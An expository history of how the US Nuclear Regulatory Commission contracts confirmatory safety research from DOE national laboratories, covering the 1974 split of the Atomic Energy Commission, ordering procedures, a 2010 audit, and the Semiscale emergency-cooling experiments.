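# National laboratories as contracted research arms for nuclear safety regulators

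## Why the nuclear regulator had no laboratories of its own

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent US agency that has, since January 1975, licensed companies to build and run civilian nuclear reactors and written the safety rules they must meet. Many of its decisions depend on experiments and computer models, yet the NRC owns almost no test facilities. It buys much of the work from the national laboratories, large research sites owned by the Department of Energy (DOE) and run by private contractors. The arrangement dates from 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

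A nuclear regulator has to judge claims about accidents that almost never happen. In the early 1970s no commercial US reactor had lost its cooling water because a large pipe broke, so the evidence had to come from scale-model tests and calculations. Most of it was held by the companies applying for licences and the manufacturers that supplied them. They had designed the safety equipment, run the tests and written the computer programs. A regulator with no research of its own could check the arithmetic and ask questions, but it could not easily tell whether a test had left out something important. Research that a regulator uses to check an applicant's safety case is called confirmatory research, as distinct from research that develops the technology.

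### What can go wrong in a reactor

Nearly all US power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. The water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, and a large reactor has tens of thousands of these tubes. In one common design, a pressure of about 150 times atmospheric keeps the water liquid at about 300°C. In the other, the water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine directly.

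Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is 6 or 7 percent of full power. For a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts at first and roughly 15 megawatts a day later, so water must keep reaching the fuel the whole time.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe break or leak drains the water that cools the fuel. If a large pipe breaks in a high-pressure reactor, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes into steam, and the fuel tubes begin to heat up within seconds. The emergency core cooling system then refills the vessel, first from tanks that empty automatically once the pressure falls, and afterwards with pumps. Getting this water to the fuel is difficult because it has to push past escaping steam, and the hot tubes may have swollen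 and narrowed the channels between them. At around 1,200°C, the zirconium in the tubes reacts quickly with steam, which adds more heat, releases hydrogen and leaves the tubes brittle enough to shatter when cold water arrives. Whether the emergency water would reach the fuel in time was the main safety dispute of the period, and the AEC held long public hearings on it in 1972 and 1973.

A severe accident goes beyond the plant's design assumptions and damages or melts the core. Molten fuel can melt through the steel vessel, and steam or burning hydrogen can threaten the containment building, the last barrier between the radioactivity and the public.

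Experiments on either kind of accident need unusual equipment: a test reactor with a pipe that operators can open on purpose, or furnaces and shielded rooms for melting fuel and collecting what it releases. In 1974 the AEC had a great deal of this equipment, at sites it had inherited or built for other purposes.

### Laboratories that the government owned and contractors ran

The AEC began work in January 1947 by taking over the plants and laboratories where the Army had developed the atomic bomb. The new civilian agency kept the Army's practice of hiring private corporations to run them, continuing in peacetime a system that the government had used only in emergencies (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*).

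Such a place is usually called a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment. The scientists, engineers and technicians work for a company, university or nonprofit that runs the site under contract, while a small federal staff sets the program and pays for it. In 1974 Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, a Western Electric subsidiary ran Sandia, and the Aerojet Nuclear Company ran much of the reactor testing in Idaho. The AEC relied on this system. The part of the AEC about to move to a new energy agency had 5,988 permanent federal employees and 85,000 contractor personnel, a ratio of roughly one to fourteen.

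Most of DOE's national laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), these are a special type of government-owned, contractor-operated center, and each exists to meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. FFRDC status adds procurement rules to this arrangement. The center may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data. In return, it must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other work or interests that could bias its advice, and it may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. Its contract runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. As of 2021, the operator of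 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had held the same contract since 1964. In July 2021 there were 42 FFRDCs, of which DOE sponsored 16 and the NRC one.

A regulator can benefit from using contractor-run laboratories because federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to their staff, so they can recruit specialists whom a government office would struggle to attract. Long contracts also let a laboratory keep a skilled team together between one agency's projects and the next. However, an agency that sets up a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) needs enough expertise of its own to review the center's performance.

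Three laboratories matter most for what follows:

- **Idaho** was the place for trying out reactors. The AEC put its testing station in the desert there, and in December 1951 engineers from another AEC laboratory, Argonne, used an experimental reactor at the site to make a token amount of electricity from nuclear heat.
- **Oak Ridge**, in Tennessee, grew out of the wartime Clinton Laboratories. It worked in chemistry, metallurgy, physics and biology, and became the country's largest supplier of radioisotopes. Its strength in reactor safety lay in materials and in the behaviour of radioactive substances.
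- **Sandia**, near Albuquerque in New Mexico, belonged to the network that engineered and produced nuclear weapons. Its later work on reactors, on accident risk and core melting, drew on that engineering background.

None of the three began as a service for a regulator.

### One agency with two jobs

In 1946, when almost all atomic energy work was military and secret, Congress put its development, production and control into a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then let private companies own reactors under licence. From then on, the AEC's five commissioners had conflicting duties to create a nuclear industry and to refuse or delay its plants when safety required.

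How unevenly the AEC divided its means between the two can be seen in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report with which the committee sent its bill to the full Senate that June. The committee called the AEC's Regulatory Division "weak and undernourished" beside the development side. Its budget figures, in millions of dollars, bear that out, though they also show regulation catching up:

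| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development and regulation together | Regulation alone | Regulation's share | Nuclear plants, from announced to operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1972 | 287 | 27 | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1974 | 386 | 54 | 14.0% | 247 |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% | 297 |

The AEC's Regulatory Division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees but almost no equipment. Its only laboratory, a small one in New Brunswick, New Jersey, worked on safeguards, the accounting and protection of nuclear material, and had no means of studying reactor accidents. The AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion in total. That figure includes weapons plants and uranium enrichment, which a safety regulator would not have needed, but all the facilities that could test a reactor were also outside the Regulatory Division.

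The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) managed safety research through its Office of Reactor Safety Research, which had a staff of 54 and belonged to the development side of the agency. The staff decided what to study, placed the work with outside contractors and followed its progress. The contractors did the research, mostly in AEC-owned facilities. When the regulators needed an experiment, they depended on the development side for the people to manage it and the facilities to run it in.

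The committee expected the regulators' workload to grow quickly. The AEC projected that the number of operating reactors would rise from 43 to 1,000 by 2000, a forecast that proved far too high. Plant owners had reported 861 abnormal occurrences in 1973, more than half of them component failures. The AEC attributed nearly half of the defects and shutdowns to possible faults in design or manufacture, so a regulator could hardly rely on the manufacturer's word.

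### The choice before Congress

By 1974 few people in Washington defended the AEC's double role. President Richard Nixon had proposed ending it by giving the agency's development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and leaving licensing to a separate commission. Congress still had to decide where safety research should go. It could leave the research with the developer, build the regulator its own laboratories, or give the regulator research managers and a right to use existing laboratories.

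Nixon's bill came close to leaving research with the developer. The licensing commission could have ordered studies, but it would have relied on ERDA's staff or outside contractors to do them. The committee thought this "largely similar to the present practice". A regulator in that position receives results and comments on them, but has few people who know enough to say that a different experiment was needed. The formal separation Congress wanted between regulator and developer would not have extended to the research evidence.

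The committee assigned all of the AEC's research facilities to ERDA, although building new laboratories for the regulator would have separated it more completely from the development side. The committee's reason was that the development side had long experience managing installations that had cost nearly $10 billion. It expected the entire reorganization, including ERDA, to add about $4 million a year to federal spending, most of it to strengthen the regulator's technical capability. That would not have paid for one test reactor, let alone the crews, fuel handling and waste storage that go with it. The committee also wrote that the regulator's research should not repeat ERDA's or take away resources that ERDA needed for its own safety research.

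The regulator was to have research managers and access to ERDA's facilities instead of its own laboratories. The committee wanted "the vast majority" of the 54 to move to the new regulator and form an office whose director would rank with the heads of reactor licensing and of safeguards. It insisted that the office be "considerably more than a skeletal staff of evaluators" of ERDA's research. The office could do research with its own staff or contract for it, and ERDA would have to supply what the regulator ordered and recover the cost. The regulator's staff would also have physical access to ERDA's facilities, including a test reactor for the next generation of designs, so that they would understand a new technology before someone applied for a licence to sell it. Safety research was to account for about $53 million of the new agency's expected operating budget of $125.4 million for fiscal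 year 1975.

The two Idaho test reactors that mattered most to the regulators were the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, built to imitate a pipe break, and the Power Burst Facility, which exposed fuel to sudden surges of power. Both were for studying light-water reactors, which industry was already buying. ERDA was spending its development money mainly on gas-cooled and fast breeder reactors, so the committee expected it to have little use for either facility and asked it to run both primarily for research that the regulator managed. ERDA and the regulator would therefore seldom need these two reactors at the same time, which made sharing the AEC's equipment easier.

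The committee faced the same question about the Environmental Protection Agency that spring and kept the agency's research and regulation together. The administration wanted to move $105 million of the agency's $112 million pollution-control research budget to ERDA. Senators Edmund Muskie and Jacob Javits objected that an agency cannot set sound pollution limits without good research and tested techniques. Senator Henry Jackson feared that ERDA would lose control of work on car engines and power stations, but he agreed that the environmental regulator needed a "confirmatory research capability". The committee sided with Muskie and Javits, and the law Congress passed that October moved only the agency's development work on alternative car engines, with a budget of about $5 million, to ERDA. Unlike the environmental agency, the nuclear regulators had no existing research program to defend,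 and any research capacity they got had to be taken from the developer.

The plan let the regulator set the research questions, control the contracts and interpret the results. It gave the regulator no control over the people who ran the experiments, who would still work for ERDA's contractors at sites funded mostly by ERDA. The committee knew that ERDA might favor nuclear power, since nearly all of its staff and funds would come from the AEC, and it wrote several provisions into the bill to prevent "a pronuclear bias". Those provisions protected coal, solar power and conservation from neglect, but the committee relied on the managers to protect the regulator's research.

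### The split of January 1975

The House and Senate settled their differences in October. The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) named the new agency the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave it an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research. The Senate bill would have transferred all the research staff concerned with licensed reactors, except those the White House budget office judged that the Energy Research and Development Administration needed, but the final text gave the regulator only the staff the budget office found necessary, and only for "confirmatory assessment" in support of licensing.

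The House approved the final bill by 372 votes to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 976*. The budget office's memorandum to President Gerald Ford, in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), described separating promotion from safety as a reform that many groups had long sought. By the memorandum's figures, ERDA would have about $4.2 billion for the fiscal year and the NRC about $140 million, a ratio of thirty to one.

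President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ceased to exist on 19 January 1975. About 6,320 of its employees went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which the Department of Energy absorbed in 1977, and 1,970 went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The laboratories at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Sandia passed to ERDA with their contractors and test reactors. The NRC received the AEC's research managers and, under section 205 of the Act, the right to order work from laboratories that another agency owned.

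## How the NRC orders work from a national laboratory

Section 205 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the NRC a right to order research but left most of the terms open. The NRC later set them in memoranda with the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, and in an internal rulebook, Management Directive 11.7.

### The legal right and its limits

The law lets the NRC order research that the Commission itself "deems" necessary for licensing and related regulation, so the NRC does not have to persuade the laboratories' owner that a question is worth studying. The heads of the offices that license reactors and nuclear materials may also recommend research. A doubt raised while reviewing an application can therefore lead to an order to a laboratory.

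The duty to supply that research "on a reimbursable basis" applies to every federal agency, not only the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then owned the laboratories. Agencies must also cooperate in setting priorities for the research the NRC requests and, as the Senate committee had wanted, open their facilities to its staff.

These duties clearly require the work to be supplied but are vague about when. Cooperating on priorities does not put an NRC experiment first in line for a busy test reactor. Section 205 also left ERDA in charge of safety at its own sites, so it had a say in how experiments there were run.

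The phrase "confirmatory assessment" comes from section 201(g), the clause that moved research staff to the new agency. If a manufacturer submitted a calculation that emergency water will reach the fuel in time, confirmatory research would test that calculation against an experiment or an independent computer model. It would not include designing a better cooling system.

Read literally, the phrase limits only the transfer of staff, and section 205 sets the broader test of what the Commission deems necessary. Officials soon treated the phrase as a limit on the research too. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the new arrangements a year after the split. Its *Development of Interagency Relationships in the Regulation of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (1976) states that the NRC's research was to be "solely confirmatory" and that developmental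 research belonged to ERDA.

GAO also wrote that the NRC "was not to build its own laboratories and facilities". GAO was describing what Congress had intended, and its account fits the Senate committee's decision to leave the test facilities with the developer. Section 205 itself contains no such ban. Its words "engaging in" research could even cover a laboratory of the NRC's own, and nothing in the section would stop a later Congress from funding one.

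### From the 1975 memorandum to the 1998 one

The NRC and ERDA negotiated first over the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, the Idaho reactor built to simulate a pipe break. They signed a memorandum on 8 August 1975 and intended it as the model for all the others. Under it, the NRC would set the experimental requirements, agree the scope, schedule and funding of each project directly with ERDA's contractor, and keep technical control. ERDA would review the safety of the work and judge whether the contractor had enough people and equipment to do the NRC's work without hampering ERDA's other research in Idaho.

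GAO warned that these two powers could affect the cost, schedule and even the objectives of the NRC's research. The memorandum also lacked a way to settle disputes. Staff in Idaho had to refer a disagreement "promptly" to their headquarters, but nobody had set a deadline or decided who would rule if the headquarters also disagreed. The agencies were already reading some provisions differently, including those on modifying the reactor, and in December 1975 they gave up on writing a single detailed agreement. The NRC's negotiator told GAO that ERDA had the advantage in all such talks because it managed the facilities and the contracts. The NRC could ask the White House budget office to step in as a last resort, but it had never done so.

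Paying for work "on a reimbursable basis" was also complicated. ERDA now ran the small New Brunswick laboratory that had once served the AEC's regulators, and the NRC used it to analyse samples of nuclear material from licensed companies. Under the proposed agreement, the NRC would have kept paying the laboratory considerably more than the analyses cost. The NRC agreed to work out its fair share from fiscal year 1977.

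DOE, ERDA's successor, signed a general memorandum with the NRC on 24 February 1978. According to a later agreement between the two agencies, the memorandum set an overall management policy for research and related work between them. A planning agreement followed that August so that each agency could foresee how much money, staff and facility time the NRC's projects would need. Under an early NRC procedure, the directors of the NRC's separate offices ordered the work, asking DOE for proposals and judging them.

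The NRC and DOE have used the same memorandum since 1998. NRC Chairman Shirley Jackson signed it on 15 October of that year, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson signed it on 24 November. It confirms that the NRC may order and pay for services from DOE's laboratories. DOE also accepts in it that those orders must meet the NRC's conflict-of-interest standards.

### One order, from request to report

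In September 2019 the NRC's Office of New Reactors, which reviewed applications for new designs, ordered a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The agreement, *Nuclear Data Assessment for Advanced Reactors* (NRC, 2019), shows how the procedure in Management Directive 11.7 applies to a small project. The steps below follow the 2017 edition of the directive (NRC, 2017).

The NRC placed the order because its staff had learned of significant gaps in the nuclear data for materials in reactors that do not use ordinary water. Several companies were preparing to apply for licences for such reactors, including gas-cooled, molten-salt and fast designs. Engineers need nuclear data, such as the probabilities that neutrons of a given energy will scatter off an atom, be absorbed by it or split it, to predict how a reactor will behave. The gaps might make those predictions far less certain than any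 the staff had dealt with before, so the staff needed to know which gaps mattered for safety.

Once an office has a need like this, it names a project manager, formally called the contracting officer's representative. The manager compares the options: the NRC's own staff, an existing agreement, a commercial firm, a DOE laboratory, another agency, or the Southwest Research Institute, which runs the NRC's only federally funded research and development center. A senior group must also approve projects of $1 million or more. Agreements should normally last no longer than five years.

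The statement of work defines the tasks and products, and the rest of the agreement follows from it. The project manager may discuss methods, equipment and timing with the laboratory beforehand but is solely responsible for drafting it, so the regulator keeps control of the research question. The directive also allows a looser form that sets out the desired result and lets the laboratory propose the method, which is useful when the NRC knows too little about a subject.

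The Oak Ridge statement divided the study into four phases and included questions about reactivity, a measure of how far a chain reaction is from holding steady.

| Stage | Task for Oak Ridge | Product | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Outline the report and the approach | Project plan | Draft four weeks after the first meeting; final version two weeks after the call to discuss it |
| Phase 1 | Identify the data that most affect reactivity in each type of reactor | Summary report | Two months after the final plan |
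| Phase 2 | Assess the uncertainties and gaps in those data | Summary report | Two months after the call on phase 1 |
| Phase 3 | Find existing experiments and measurements on irradiated fuel that could test the data | Summary report | Two months after the call on phase 2 |
| Phase 4 | Calculate how the uncertainties affect safety measures, such as how firmly the control rods can shut the reactor down | Draft, then public report | Draft ten months after the call on phase 3; final report two months after the NRC's comments |

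These deadlines allowed a total of more than nineteen months, not counting the NRC's reading time, but the agreement ran for twelve and a half months, from 16 September 2019 to 30 September 2020. Oak Ridge would have had to finish well ahead of the individual deadlines or ask for an extension.

**Justifying the choice of a laboratory.** Federal agencies may not buy from one another in order to avoid competition among private suppliers. The project manager therefore has to show that at least one of six grounds applies:

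- the work needs a rare skill or combination of skills
- it needs special facilities or equipment
- it depends on patents or proprietary information
- the laboratory has knowledge from earlier work that another supplier could not acquire without much time and effort
- the work is urgent
- the order supports a capability that the country must keep for a national emergency

Except when relying on the last ground, the manager must also declare that the order will not put DOE or its contractors in direct competition with private firms. The Oak Ridge agreement includes this declaration, qualified by "to the best of our knowledge".

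The NRC considers a laboratory's independence in a separate conflict-of-interest check, for which the laboratory discloses similar work it has done, is doing or plans to do for others. Greater independence from the nuclear industry is not one of the six grounds, although a regulator might well prefer a government laboratory for that reason.

If the manager expects a project to cost $150,000 or more, they prepare an independent cost estimate and keep it from the laboratory. A contracting officer, who unlike the manager has legal power to commit the NRC's money, then asks the laboratory for a technical and cost proposal. The manager assesses the proposed method and staff, and the officer compares the price with the estimate. The NRC and the laboratory negotiate any differences and sign.

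The NRC and DOE sign an agreement between government bodies. The company or nonprofit that operates the laboratory still works under its own contract with DOE, and the NRC's terms only supplement that contract. The NRC can withdraw an order, but it cannot replace the operator or change how the operator runs the site.

The Oak Ridge study had a ceiling of $418,000, of which the NRC committed $100,000 at the start. Once the laboratory had spent that sum, it could stop work until the NRC added more, and any further spending was at its own risk. Another NRC agreement with Oak Ridge had a ceiling of $990,000 and initial funding of $150,000. Paying in instalments limits the NRC's loss if a project goes badly, but the laboratory cannot count on the full amount when planning its staff. The NRC classed the 2019 study as work whose cost it would not recover through fees from a particular applicant.

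The laboratory reports its technical progress, spending, staff hours and problems by the 20th of each month. DOE bills the NRC through a Treasury system that transfers money between agencies. After the transfer, the project manager compares the bill with the monthly report, and the NRC takes back any amount it successfully disputes or cannot resolve with DOE.

The manager can steer the work by approving a method or shifting emphasis between tasks, but only in writing and within the agreed scope. If a key researcher will be away for more than 30 working days, the laboratory must tell the NRC and obtain its approval for a substitute. This requirement matters in a field such as nuclear data, where the NRC is paying largely for the judgment of a few specialists. To supervise the Oak Ridge study more closely, the NRC planned to send two staff members to the laboratory for two days after phase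 3. If a project stalls, the contracting officer can suspend it for up to 90 days, or longer with good reason, and either side can end the agreement.

Experiments have costs that a desk study like this one does not. The NRC pays to dispose of radioactive or chemical waste that its project necessarily produces. If a laboratory dedicates a facility exclusively to NRC work and the remaining contamination comes only from that work, the NRC also pays to remove it. Otherwise the facility's owner pays for decommissioning, which is a considerable advantage to the NRC of sharing a laboratory.

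Oak Ridge's final report was to appear in the NUREG/CR series, in which the NRC publishes its contractors' research. The NRC comments on the draft, can require corrections and can withhold acceptance until the laboratory makes them. Researchers who want to publish a paper or give a talk based on the project must send the NRC the text and allow at least 60 days for comment.

Disagreements over the text go up through managers at both organizations and finally to an ombudsman at the laboratory. If that fails, the NRC can keep the work out of its own series and have the laboratory publish it with a notice that the views are not the NRC's. This gives researchers a way to publish unclassified findings that the regulator dislikes. However, under the same agreement, the NRC owns every document the project produces, and the laboratory cannot use those documents without written permission. The researchers'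 freedom therefore depends on which clause the NRC relies on.

### What the auditors found in 2010

The Oak Ridge agreement shows what the rules require. *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, is the best source on how NRC offices applied an earlier edition of them. On 13 July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with DOE laboratories, worth about $365 million over their full terms. Of these, 158 were to last between one and five years, 20 between five and ten, and seven a year or less. The longest had been running since 1997 and covered environmental reviews by the Pacific Northwest laboratory for plant licence renewals.

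| NRC office | Agreements | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Research | 119 | 151.5 |
| New Reactors | 11 | 147.2 |
| Nuclear Reactor Regulation | 31 | 28.3 |
| Federal and State Materials and Environmental Management Programs | 8 | 17.3 |
| Nuclear Security and Incident Response | 10 | 9.4 |
| Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards | 4 | 9.2 |
| International Programs | 3 | 2.3 |
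| All offices | 186 | 365.1 |

The research office placed most of the orders but accounted for only about two-fifths of their value. The Office of New Reactors had nearly as much money in 11 agreements as the research office had in 119. By 2009 the laboratories were doing much of their work directly for the licensing offices, as well as the research that Congress had discussed in 1974.

The auditors worked from March to December 2009. They drew a random sample of 37 agreement files, a fifth of the total, and examined the 38 justifications in them for choosing a laboratory (one file held two). The auditors judged that 20 of the 38 did not show why a laboratory was a better choice than a commercial firm. In 32 cases they found no sign that the office had considered what commercial firms could do, though the report gives this figure as 32 of 38 justifications in one place and 32 of 37 files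 in another. The auditors were satisfied with how the agency handled conflicts of interest.

Some justifications were based on abilities that were far from unique. One office chose a laboratory to examine metal from a salvaged reactor vessel head because the laboratory had a radiation-shielded workshop and could analyse metals, but private companies and nonprofits had such facilities too. Another office said that only its chosen laboratory could survey the latest instruments and control systems, although many organizations could have done this. Other justifications cited the need to see companies' secrets, which companies routinely share under confidentiality agreements.

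The auditors also described to executives at a private research organization 18 kinds of work that the NRC had given to laboratories for their "unique abilities". The executives were confident that their organization could do 12 of them. The auditors acknowledged that this was not proof, and it is weak evidence because the executives had an interest in winning the work and nobody tested their claim. But most of the 12 were calculations, surveys, databases or technical advice, so the argument that the NRC needs national laboratories for their test reactors and shielded rooms does not apply to them.

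The auditors traced the weak justifications partly to the directive, which required an office to cite one of the five grounds then allowed but did not say what evidence the office needed. Many files only named a ground. The auditors also blamed a lack of outside review. Offices awarded and managed their own agreements, and only those above $1 million went to reviewers elsewhere in the agency. As a result, 146 of the 186 agreements had received no independent review before the award. The agency's contracts division had tried to make offices advertise for other suppliers first, but the effort had stalled.

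The audit shows that the NRC could not demonstrate it was getting good value from the laboratories, and that staying with a familiar one took little effort. The auditors did not assess whether the laboratories were the right choice or did good work. A project manager who had worked with a laboratory for years might have known why no firm could match it but never written the reason down.

The NRC also did not know whether DOE's auditors had challenged the laboratory charges it was paying. DOE's inspector general oversaw the laboratories' internal auditing, but the NRC did not receive the results because the 1998 memorandum made no provision for sharing them. The NRC's auditors looked at eight DOE reports covering parts of fiscal years 2004 to 2007. These listed $11.1 million in questioned or unresolved costs, of which $8.4 million was still outstanding. The reports did not show how much of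 that, if any, concerned work for the NRC.

### What changed, and the rules now

NRC managers accepted the findings and all seven recommendations. Four concerned the justifications. The auditors wanted offices to research the market, record their reasons and submit every justification to the contracts division, and they wanted interim guidance in place until the NRC could revise the directive. The other three recommendations were to set a timetable for better market research, get access to DOE's audit results, and give formal authority to the international office, which had been placing orders without it since a wording change in 2007.

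The NRC issued a revised directive in January 2012 (NRC, 2012) and replaced it in July 2017. By 2017 the rules on choosing a supplier were much tighter. A justification had to include the results of market research, and a contracting officer had to approve it whatever the price. An office could no longer cite a laboratory's earlier experience as grounds for follow-on work unless the office had looked properly for commercial alternatives. Contracting officers had also taken over awarding agreements from the separate offices. Only a new sample of files could show whether the justifications became more convincing.

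Choosing a laboratory has become easier since the audit because the NRC can now do so to preserve a capability for a national emergency, a reason that was not among the five the auditors listed. This lets the NRC place an order partly to maintain a laboratory's skills or equipment, without having to declare that the work does not compete with private firms. There is a case for this, because a test facility that closes for lack of orders may be impossible to replace when a regulator next needs it. But it also lets the regulator take the supplier's needs into account in its decision.

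The 2017 directive provides for NRC offices to receive updated laboratory prices each year, "as necessary". These prices help a contracting officer judge a proposal, while an audit checks whether a laboratory's past charges were proper. The auditors had wanted the NRC and DOE to amend their memorandum so that audit reports would reach the NRC in time to be useful. Both the 2017 directive and the 2019 Oak Ridge agreement still cite the November 1998 memorandum.

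In October 2025, DOE and the NRC updated a separate 2019 memorandum on how they coordinate reviews of advanced reactors (Rorie, 2025, *DOE, NRC update MOU on responsibilities for new nuclear projects*). Laboratory orders still rest on section 205, the 1998 memorandum and the 2017 directive, which the NRC can amend through separate announcements.

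## Experiments the laboratories ran for the NRC

The accident experiments that the NRC ordered relied on the laboratories' test equipment, whereas the Oak Ridge study of nuclear data needed little more than computers and a few specialists. In a 1986 account to Congress of what the research money had bought, NRC staff said that DOE's laboratories did most of the work. The largest project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor in Idaho. Smaller programs at Idaho, Oak Ridge and Sandia covered the emergency cooling water, the fuel, the steel reactor vessel, the containment building and the electrical cables that control safety equipment.

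### Semiscale and the missing emergency water

Semiscale was a model of a reactor's cooling system, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Idaho engineers built it to study how cooling water behaves when a pipe breaks and pressure collapses, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*. The AEC's reactor development division, under Milton Shaw, paid for and directed the work, and the Aerojet Nuclear Company took over the operation. The AEC's regulators needed to know whether emergency water would reach the core after a break, as applicants' calculations assumed.

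In some of the tests between November 1970 and March 1971, steam pressure kept all of the emergency water out of the core, a result that Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* calls unexpected. *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes three runs in detail. The apparatus had a single loop of piping and a vessel with 120 heater rods, each heated over only 9 inches (23 centimetres) of its length. The crew pressurized the water to nearly 2,300 pounds per square inch, about the pressure in a power plant, and then burst a metal disc to open a hole one-tenth the area of the pipe. Instruments recorded pressure, temperature, density and flow as the pressure fell over 50 to 55 seconds.

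In earlier runs, emergency water had collected at the bottom of the vessel and then shot out through the break as soon as the injection ended. The engineers suspected the nitrogen that pushes the water out of its tank, since some of the gas had followed the water into the vessel. In test 848 they shut off most of the nitrogen with a valve. In test 849 they closed the valve sooner, which kept out all the gas but also about 5 percent of the water. They ran test 850 without emergency water for comparison.

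The tank held 2.6 cubic feet (74 litres) of water, enough to cover the core. Injection began 9 or 10 seconds after the break and lasted less than half a minute. Steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of the water out of the break. The bottom of the vessel never held more than about 75 pounds (34 kilograms) of water, too little to reach the heater rods, and the steam eventually expelled nearly all of that. Keeping the nitrogen out did not help, and the rods' temperatures were much the same as in the test without emergency water.

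Staff from Idaho went to Washington to explain the results to officials who doubted that they applied to a large reactor. The AEC nevertheless issued stricter interim criteria in 1971, which took effect without the usual time for comment. After the long public hearings, it adopted a permanent rule that limited the fuel tubes to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Appendix K to the rule listed the assumptions that applicants had to use. One, based on the Semiscale results, was that a pressurized water reactor (the design that keeps its water liquid under high pressure) loses all the emergency water injected during the early, violent part of the accident.

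The tests removed the experimental grounds for assuming that emergency cooling water would reach the core. They did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant, and Olson wrote that the differences between Semiscale and a large reactor made "invalid any direct extrapolation" of the results. But without evidence from a larger system, the AEC had good reason to make applicants assume that the water would not reach the core.

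### Why a small model can mislead

Shrinking a reactor vessel increases its wall area relative to its volume. Halving every length cuts the wall area to a quarter and the volume to an eighth, so each litre of water touches twice as much metal. Emergency cooling water has to run down the downcomer, a narrow ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall. Hot walls boil some of the water, and the steam blows upward against the rest. Hanson, Cartmill and colleagues (1974), in *ECC Performance in the Semiscale Geometry*, calculated that Semiscale's downcomer had about ten times as much wall area for its volume as a power reactor's. The model therefore exaggerated how long hot walls would delay the water in a power reactor.

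Hanson and colleagues also ran air and water through a transparent plastic vessel to find out how fast a gas must rise to hold back falling water. A standard formula, the Wallis correlation, uses this quantity:

j* = j × √[ρ₁ / (g × D × (ρ₂ − ρ₁))]

Here j is the volume of gas flowing through each unit of area per second, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities of the gas and the water, g is the acceleration of gravity and D is a measure of the gap's width. If the gas stops the water at the same value of j* in every vessel, the gas speed needed to stop it rises with the square root of D. Steam would have to flow about 3.2 times as fast to keep water out of a gap ten times as wide, so a full-size reactor would be easier to refill than a model.

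When the researchers varied the gap from 0.49 to 1.58 inches, however, their results fell on a single line only after they removed D from the formula. Without D, the steam speed that stops the water is the same at every size, and the advantage of a large reactor disappears. Researchers could not tell from small vessels which version of the formula held at full scale. By 1978 experimenters with a one-fifteenth-scale vessel had fitted nearly all the small-scale data to one formula, but they still had no reliable way to extend it to a power plant.

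Details of the apparatus also affected the results. In the single-loop tests, water injected into the bottom part of the vessel was expelled. In a later version of Semiscale, with one full loop and part of a second, Hanson and colleagues found that water injected there stayed.

The NRC took over the funding and technical direction of Semiscale after 1975, while EG&G Idaho ran the equipment under its contract with DOE. The rebuilt model was about 1/1,500 the size of a commercial plant and had 25 full-length heater rods. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where water escaped through a stuck valve, made research on small leaks more urgent. *Results of Semiscale Mod-2C Small-Break (5%) Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiments* (Loomis and Streit, 1986) describes a pair of small-leak tests that differed only in the amount of water that could bypass the core, which was 0.9 percent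 of the flow in one and 3.0 percent in the other. The laboratory ran more than a hundred tests in Semiscale.

A larger test facility reduces the problem of scale but does not remove it. The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor had less than 2 percent of the output of a typical plant, and Robert Pollard of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Time that testing it was "like using a kite to prove a moon rocket will work." Engineers usually respond by running similar tests at several sizes and checking whether one computer model, or safety code, can predict all the results. This works only if no new behaviour appears at sizes between the largest test and the full plant.

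The NRC was eventually able to test emergency cooling in a full-size vessel through the 2D/3D program, sharing the cost and the work with Japan and West Germany. The Germans built the vessel, with a steam supply in place of the core. Much of the cooling water ran down the side away from the break while the steam left on the other side, a pattern that narrow models had largely hidden.

The NRC relaxed the emergency cooling rule in September 1988. The final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), let plant owners replace the fixed assumptions of Appendix K with realistic calculations if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted 95 percent as high enough. The temperature limit stayed at 2,200°F, and owners could keep using the old method. In 1986, the NRC had given Congress a Westinghouse manager's estimate that savings would be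 $3 million to $6 million per plant each year.

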